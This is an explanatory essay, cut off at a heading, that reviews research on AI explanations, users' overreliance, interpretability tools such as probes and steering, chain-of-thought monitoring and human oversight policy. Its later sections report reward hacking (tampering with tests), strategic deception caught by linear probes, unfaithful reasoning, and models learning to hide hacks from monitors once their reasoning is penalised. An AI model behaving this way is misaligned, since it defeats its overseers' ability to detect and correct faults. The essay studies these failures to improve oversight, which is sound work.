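Suppose a model estimates that a New York apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms will sell for $1.6 million, and a buyer wants to know why. The table shows five kinds of explanation she might get. (The first example comes from a real model, and the others are fictional.)

| Kind of explanation | What the buyer might see |
|---|---|
| A simple model that she can read whole | Each bathroom adds $350,000 to the price, and each square foot adds $1,000 |
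| A score for each input's influence | The bathrooms raised this estimate by $450,000, and the size raised it by $150,000 |
| Similar past cases | Three apartments much like this one sold for $1.5 million, $1.6 million and $1.8 million |
| Stated confidence | There is a 70% chance that the estimate is within $100,000 of the sale price |
| A language model's written reasons | Buyers in this area pay extra for a second bathroom, and the apartment is large for a one-bedroom |

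Many tools calculate influence scores as *Shapley values*, a method from game theory. The method measures how much the estimate changes when the model receives each fact about the apartment, and averages that change over every order in which the facts could arrive. Say the model estimates $1.0 million when it knows nothing about the apartment, $1.4 million when it has only the number of bathrooms, $1.1 million when it has only the size, and $1.6 million when it has both. In millions of dollars, the scores are:

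bathrooms = [(1.4 − 1.0) + (1.6 − 1.1)] / 2 = 0.45

size = [(1.1 − 1.0) + (1.6 − 1.4)] / 2 = 0.15

The scores add up to $0.6 million, the difference between the model's starting estimate and its final one. But a model usually can't run with an input missing, so the tool has to replace the missing input with zero, the average, or values from other apartments, for example. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight replacement methods and found that the ranking of the same inputs can depend on which method is used.

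Only the readable model shows the buyer the whole calculation. Influence scores summarise how much each input affected a single estimate. Similar cases and stated confidence can help her judge how much to trust the estimate, but they don't show how the model calculated it. Written reasons may have little to do with the calculation.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining an unreadable model after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models people can read. The tutorial *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. Its example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google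 replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's secret model.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, raise a logical objection to a common kind of tool, which explains a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, there would be no black box left to explain, because people could read the simpler model instead. If it is imperfect, it may misdescribe the original, and the user cannot tell when. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test an AI system's predictions and certify its performance, though they accept that explanation tools can still help developers find faults.

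One reply to Rudin is that a good readable model may not exist. For data that fit in a table, such as credit records, there is evidence that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. But the systems that now recognise images and write text work well largely because of internal values that nobody can read. A hospital that insisted on a readable scan tool might end up with a less accurate one and miss more bleeds.

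Another reply is that people may not make better decisions with a model just because they can read it. Rudin's argument is mainly about whether an explanation is true, and a user can misuse or ignore a true explanation.

### Reading a model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Only some participants could see the multipliers. The researchers designed both versions to give the same estimates on nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour would come from how the model looked.

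In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price each time. Most then judged 12 new apartments. For each one, they guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. A comparison group had no model.

People who could read the simpler model were best at guessing its estimates but followed them no more closely than other participants did. Following the estimates more closely would have made people more accurate on ordinary apartments, where those with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model alone.

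The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to see whether people would correct a bad estimate. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's multipliers, which explained the mistake, corrected the estimate less than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

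The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a readable model no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more, and a readable model was a significant disadvantage only for those who didn't see the warning. Simplicity also mattered, since people in the first two experiments who saw all eight multipliers were the worst at predicting the model's estimates and at estimating ordinary prices.

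These participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the multipliers. A property valuer who used the same model every day might soon learn to distrust it on apartments with many bathrooms. The researchers had read the model, which is how they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. A readable model can therefore help a developer or inspector who looks for faults in advance, or who wants to confirm that a model used in court does not use race, even if it does not help a hurried user with a particular case.

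### Explanations that make people agree

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its outputs. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in this evidence, which was that the AI system was much more accurate than the people in nearly all the studies they reviewed. In one study, people working alone were 51% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was 87% accurate, and people given its help and explanations were 75% accurate. When the system is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it any better.

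Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI system was built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that could classify text but not hold a conversation. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

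Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. For the logic questions, no program at the time could write good reasons, so a researcher wrote a short argument for whichever answer the system recommended.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, also better than the system alone. With highlights added, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's choice made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanations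 mostly made people more willing to accept the system's choice (a shift in threshold, in signal-detection terms).

The logic questions show how this can happen. The researcher wrote a reasonable-sounding argument for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so the existence of a good argument told participants nothing about whether the answer was right. (The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations helped when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those errors for themselves.)

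Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They may still have struggled with the system's confident errors.

Explanations also seem to make professionals more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, who judged cases such as loan applications and card payments. They saw a risk score from a fairly simple model, either alone or with one of the eight types of Shapley values. None of the eight significantly changed accuracy, although the estimates are uncertain enough that a moderate gain or loss is possible. Three of the types raised the odds of a higher confidence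 rating by about 50–60%. A company that chose its explanations by asking analysts which they found clear could easily pick one that does not help, since even the type rated clearest did not significantly improve accuracy.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also tested explanations in the randomised study of 457 clinicians mentioned earlier, in which a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Among the clinicians who saw heat maps of the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the system, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

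### When checking is worth the effort

People may ignore an explanation because using it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, though often an unconscious one. In their account, a person weighs effort against potential gain when deciding whether to do the task herself, check the AI system's answer, or accept it without checking.

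A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *e* be the chance that the system is wrong, *B* the benefit of catching an error, and *C* the cost of a check that would catch it. Checking pays off on average only if:

e × B > C

If catching an error is worth $1, a check is worth up to 20 cents of effort when the system is wrong 20% of the time, but only up to one cent when it is wrong 1% of the time. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes, but many explanations hardly reduce it. A student who wants to check an answer about a passage gains little from an explanation that takes as long to read as the passage.

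Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test this account in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The drawn route made no difference in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes, but it did not. In the hardest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, the route reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often. Following the drawn route is far easier than solving a maze of that size.

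The other studies varied the other terms in the inequality. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easy to check, such as a drawn route, than when it was a long written list of moves ("left, up, right"). It also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. People valued the AI system's help more, in money, when its explanations were easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

This account fits the earlier failures well. Highlighted words do not save much effort when a beer review takes 17 seconds to judge, and the people pricing apartments earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. But mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall is clearly invalid. A heat map on an X-ray shows where the model's output came from but proves nothing about the diagnosis, so the doctor still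 has to work out whether the patient is ill. Easier checking helps only if the explanation contains something the user can check against the facts.

### Explaining what an agent did

Checking an agent's work is more like checking the hardest maze, because repeating the work by hand may take an hour. A good explanation could therefore save a lot of effort. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for such an explanation in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched websites and carried out tasks in a browser, and its standard display listed every step with a summary and screenshots.

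In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves with this display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family were not Washington residents. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist, though each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often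 said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can carry it out badly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant step. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025. The table gives the results, including Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two means measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

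| Measure | Standard display | New display | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they do not seem to have found more. Based on the published percentages and averages, they appear to have missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the standard display. Participants who missed an error with the new display were more confident that they were right, which might make them less likely to check again.

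These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Across all answers, the time saving was smaller (g = −0.29). Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a benefit that busier people would get.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks also contributed to the false confidence. The checklist repeated the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. In a maze, people could see the wall for themselves, but here they relied on the agent to report whether a requirement was met.

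### Explanations that help people tell right from wrong

Some recent studies are more encouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents, which used models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence and written reasons before settling on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, while an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

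In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent set out the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A team that went by confidence would have chosen carbon, but anyone who read the reasons could check the arithmetic in seconds. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7. Across the tournaments, when the players and the AI disagreed, confidence predicted who was right only slightly better than chance.

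Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues also examined which of 57 features of the explanations were associated with correct answers, and which with the answers people chose. People favoured explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question, while correct answers more often came with coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both.

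The tournaments were not a controlled experiment, so agents that cited clues well may have been better in other ways too. An observer who watched recordings judged that the teams made only about 4% of their choices because of an explanation, and 55% because AI agents agreed with each other. The players also knew enough about trivia to tell whether a clue supported an answer, while patients often cannot tell whether the medical study a chatbot cites supports its answer.

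Another approach is to tell people where a model tends to fail, without explaining how it works. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 participants to judge from facts such as age and education whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to group the people being judged by how often the first model was wrong about them. Some participants could see both the first model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for people similar to the one they were judging. This resembles an explanation by past cases, except that it reports how often the model was right about those cases.

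| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. They also beat the 80% they would have scored by always following the model. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they had about twice the odds of accepting a correct prediction and were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong one, so their sensitivity improved.

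How much the disclosure helped depended on how well the figures signalled the model's errors. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the errors came with a low figure for confidence or past accuracy and half came with a high one. When the figure was low, the odds that participants accepted the error fell by about 40–45%. When it was high, the odds nearly tripled in the group that saw confidence and nearly doubled in the group that saw past accuracy. If more of the errors had come with high figures, the same display could have made participants' decisions worse.

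General warnings seem to have less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They first told some participants that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the result even though the lesion was the same. In some comparisons, this warning changed how closely participants' trust in individual assessments matched the system's performance, but the effect was inconsistent and did not appear in a general questionnaire about trust. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident assessments made little difference.

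Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because they never learned which assessments were right. The study also did not ask them to accept or overrule any assessments, so it cannot show whether the warning would have improved their decisions. A general warning might not improve them, because someone who learns that blurred photographs cause errors may trust the system less on every photograph unless she can also tell which ones are too blurred.

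The explanations that raised sensitivity looked different when the output was wrong, and people could quickly see the difference. A maze route crossed a wall, a calculation contained an error, or the model had a poor record on people like the one in question. Highlighted words, influence scores and tidy accounts of an agent's plan tend to look similar whether the output is right or wrong, so they are more likely to raise agreement or confidence. Stated confidence can have either effect, depending on how well it separates a system's errors from its successes. A developer can test which effect an explanation has by showing it to users with both right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they overrule.

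## Can developers correct a model by examining its internals or its reasoning?

An explanation may help a user reject one bad output, but it doesn't change the model. A developer can measure what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, and can also read the model's reasoning if it writes that out first, as many models now do. Either source might help with both parts of control: telling when a model needs correcting, and correcting it.

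Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) review mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Researchers in the field hope it does, but according to the review, it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Three tools

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each of the 28 layers produces 3,584 activations per token. People can rarely interpret a single activation on its own.

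A *linear probe* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a developer wants to know whether they differ between messages from patients in danger and harmless messages. She runs a few hundred labelled messages through the model and averages the activations at one layer over each message's tokens, so that each message becomes a single list of numbers. She then fits a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

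score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. She fits the weights to best separate dangerous messages from harmless ones, then checks the formula on messages she held back. If it works, the activations contain enough information to tell the two apart, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

A probe finds only what the developer decided to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to describe each list of activations as a mixture of *features* and then rebuild the list from that description. Its training penalises it for using many features at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with 16,384 features and reports that typically fewer than 1% are active on any input. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable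 thing. One might be active on "integral" and "derivative", and another on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress".

*Steering* changes the activations while the model is running. The developer averages the activations from cases the model handled well, does the same for cases it handled badly, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction, v, which she adds to the activations as the model writes:

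new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The developer can also steer with an autoencoder by turning some features up or down and rebuilding the activations from the new feature values. Neither method changes the model's weights, so she can switch the steering off at any time.

Probes and autoencoders can help detect a problem, while steering is an attempt to correct it.

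### Finding hazards without fixing them

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether tools like these can correct a model's mistakes. They gave Qwen 400 patient messages and asked whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged that 144 of the messages contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. Qwen flagged 65 of those 144 (45%) and 40 of the 256 harmless messages.

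A probe did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982 at its best layer. This is the same measure as the AUC in the lie-detection experiment, and here it means that a randomly chosen hazard had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. So the activations contained enough information to pick out many hazards that the model's answers missed.

Basu and colleagues then tried to fix the misses. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model whose maker built in a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can read and adjust. The table shows the main results. The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the messages that a physician wrote.

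| Model | Change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Turn off concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B | Turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen | Adjust 20 autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | Steer at strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen | Steer in a random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
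| Qwen | Steer at strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

In Steerling-8B, a model meant to be interpretable, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The concepts nearly always had values close to zero and contributed little to the model's output.

Only strong steering clearly helped. At strength 10, it raised the number of hazards Qwen detected from 65 to 80, which still left 64 undetected. The gain was probably not just the effect of disturbing the model, because at strength 5 a random direction corrected three misses but caused nine new ones, while the chosen direction had a net gain of ten detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

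### What did the probe pick up?

A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard messages for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. A probe could therefore score well just by telling invented messages from real ones. A probe that did this perfectly but used no medical information would have an AUROC of about 0.83 and classify 80% of the messages correctly.

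The actual probe classified about 96% of messages correctly, making about 15 mistakes. A probe that used only the source would make 80, so this one must have used other information too. But Basu and colleagues do not report its accuracy on the real messages alone, which are the ones a hospital considering the probe would care about. Those messages contained only 12 hazards, so a probe that makes 15 mistakes could have missed them all.

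The probe may also reveal little about the model. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words, so the presence of words like "overdose" may have been enough to identify the hazards. Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But a simple program that counted words might also have found the hazards, and its success would not show that the model knew about them. Barez and colleagues say researchers need to think carefully about what follows from the presence of information in a network.

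The 53-point difference also comes from subtracting a detection rate (45%) from an AUROC (98%), which measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly and Qwen's answers were correct for 70%, so a large gap remains, whatever its cause.

### How bad was the steering?

The scoring of Qwen's answers makes the steering results hard to interpret. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor" or "same day". But the prompt said that a care coordinator had passed the message on, so Qwen often gave its advice in the third person ("contact the patient's healthcare provider"), wording the list did not include. With a better list, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed had probably been detected.

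The researchers calculated the steering direction from the difference between answers that the first list had counted as hits and as misses, so the direction may partly be one that makes the model write "call your doctor". In that case, some of the 19 repairs are only changes of wording. Basu and colleagues reply that the flawed list does not bias the comparison because it applied to both steered and unsteered answers. That would be true if steering did not change the model's phrasing, but nobody checked whether it did.

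The paper also doesn't report how many harmless messages the steered model flagged. A model that recommends a doctor more often will catch more hazards even if it is no better at recognising them. Without the number of false alarms, we can't tell whether steering improved the model's recognition of hazards or only made it flag more messages.

The autoencoder result is even weaker evidence. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, while researchers commonly use hundreds of millions or more. About 9% of its features were active on each token, compared with the usual figure of under 1%, so it had hardly learned to be sparse. The measured effect was exactly zero in every setting, including with random features and doubled strength. Basu and colleagues think later layers cancelled out the change. But rebuilding activations from a poor autoencoder usually changes a model's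 answers at least a little, so I would not rule out a software fault.

Both models are also small, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), so the study is weak evidence of what steering could do in the leading models of late 2026. It does show that a developer can detect a fault well and still be unable to correct it. Basu and colleagues suggest further training as an alternative, which changes the weights themselves. Developers already correct most faults that way, though OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that training can also introduce new ones.

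### A probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues propose using their probe as a warning system, even though it can't repair the model. The hospital would leave the model's answer unchanged and send the flagged message to a nurse.

Whether this works depends on how common hazards are, as it does with a human reviewer. Suppose the probe catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages (both figures are invented). Hazards made up 6% of the real messages in the study. Out of 1,000 such messages, the probe would flag 54 of the 60 hazards and 47 harmless messages, so the nurse would read about 100 messages and find a hazard in about half of them. If only one message in 1,000 were a hazard, she would read more than 50 false alarms for each hazard she found.

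For this job, a separate program that reads only the messages might serve the hospital just as well. A probe is more useful when the activations reveal something the text does not, and deception is the obvious case. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used simple examples of honesty and dishonesty to train probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Qwen. They then tested the probes on the same model in more realistic situations, such as when it concealed insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

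These results are far better than anyone got from steering Qwen, but the researchers still judged the probe inadequate as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each deceptive response. A developer could pass the flagged responses to a slower, more careful check, which would take less work than applying that check to every response.

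A probe also works only on the model it was fitted to, so the developer has to refit and retest it after an update. An operator that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so it has to rely on the developer to install a probe-based alarm.

### Labelling thousands of features

An autoencoder could help a developer find problems that she did not think to look for. Auditors have used one to help uncover an objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model. But somebody first has to work out what the autoencoder's features stand for. Kim and colleagues say there are usually between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, and researchers who check features by hand typically manage about a hundred.

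They therefore give the work to language models. One model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "terms from mathematics". Another model then uses the description to try to pick out the passages that activate the feature. If it does no better than chance, the description is probably bad.

Kim and colleagues object that language models both write and score the descriptions, with no correct answer to check them against. Different models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and different scoring methods can give the same description conflicting scores. A low score could mean either that the description is poor or that the feature has no clear meaning.

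A good score can mislead too. Some features seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, for which a different feature is active instead. For example, a developer might find a feature labelled "instructions for fraud" and use it to trigger an alarm. If the feature happens to be inactive for fraud involving invoices, the alarm will miss those cases, and she couldn't tell this from the label.

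To address this, Kim and colleagues collect descriptions from three language models and score each one in three ways. People then judge a small sample of features, and a program extends their judgments to the rest. Agreement between the three models is some evidence that a description is right, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases. Someone who plans to rely on a particular feature would do better to test it directly, by writing new passages that should and should not activate it.

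### Does written reasoning show what drives an answer?

Developers can read a model's written reasoning without any such translation. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can be sensible and even correct, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do next.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model gave the hinted answer only with the hint, the hint had presumably caused that answer, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

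Following a hint takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything down. On a harder task, such as planning a long piece of work, a model may need to write down the steps to carry them out, and a reader can then see them. A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025), calls findings on monitoring written reasoning very promising as long as models depend on it in this way. It says monitoring could still fail if the reasoning makes a harmful plan sound legitimate, or if models come to do complex reasoning internally.

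There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might tamper with the tests its program has to pass. The monitor caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

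Written reasoning can help a monitor detect problems even if it is unfaithful quite often, because the monitor needs it to mention a problem when there is one, not to explain fully how the model reached its answer. But reasoning that mentions no problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### A penalty for the wrong thing

A developer who sees bad behaviour in a model's reasoning might naturally penalise the model for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

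Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

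If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, a 26% rise would bring the total to 126 by the end. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. This is only a rough guide, since the 26% refers to indirect signs of hacking. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

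An example shows why this can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 0.5 points if its reasoning mentions a hack. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a hack always passes.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Hacks the tests and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Hacks the tests and does not mention it | 1.0 |

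If the penalty depends on what the model's reasoning contains, training favours hacking the tests without mentioning it there, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The penalty would discourage hacking itself only if it depended on what the model did to the tests, regardless of its reasoning.

In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was now hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Baker and colleagues got a similar result when they deliberately penalised a model for reasoning that their monitor flagged. The model learned to hack without mentioning it.

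Making the reasoning look better can therefore reduce a developer's control. After the penalty, the model may misbehave about as much as before, but a monitor that usually detected the misbehaviour may now detect it less often. The same could happen with a probe if the developer trained the model to keep the probe's score low, because the model might learn to produce the same behaviour from activations that the probe does not detect.

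Google gives the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers need to take care to follow such a policy, since they may expose the reasoning to a grader unintentionally. According to a heading in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

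Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, and nobody knew this at its release because a test for it did not exist yet. The ability makes a lack of warning signs in a model's reasoning even less reassuring, though it does not show that the model is hiding anything.

A developer can instead train a model to mention what influenced it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first trained a model to acknowledge cues in a question that pointed to an answer, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were hacks that its reasoning did not reveal, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first step. The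 training did not stop the hacking, but it would let the developer see that the scoring that rewarded it needed fixing.

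## What makes human oversight effective?

Developers can sometimes detect a model's faults from its internals or its written reasoning, but they can't reliably remove them. Many laws and company policies therefore require a person to watch the system and overrule it when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

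Green objects that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a city wants to use a score that often wrongly marks benefit claimants as likely fraudsters. Critics would normally ask why the city should use it at all. With an oversight policy, the city can answer that a caseworker makes every final decision, even if nobody has counted how many of the score's mistakes caseworkers catch.

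The first objection has more evidence behind it. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But even a weak reviewer can be worth having when missed errors do enough harm. The second objection depends on what the city would have done without the policy. If it would have used the score anyway, claimants are better off with a caseworker who catches a few mistakes than with nobody checking.

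Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, requiring them to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. This would be hard on small agencies that can't afford experiments, but those agencies would also struggle to notice when their oversight fails.

### The nearest person takes the blame

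In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had given one person the job of watching an uneventful road for hours, which people are known to do badly.

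Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. For example, a radiologist signs the report on a head scan, but the hospital chose the AI tool and decided how many scans she has to read in an hour. If the hospital asks her for an explanation only when she disagrees with the tool, agreeing is the safer choice for her, and fear of blame may make her want stronger evidence before she overrules it.

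### What an overseer needs

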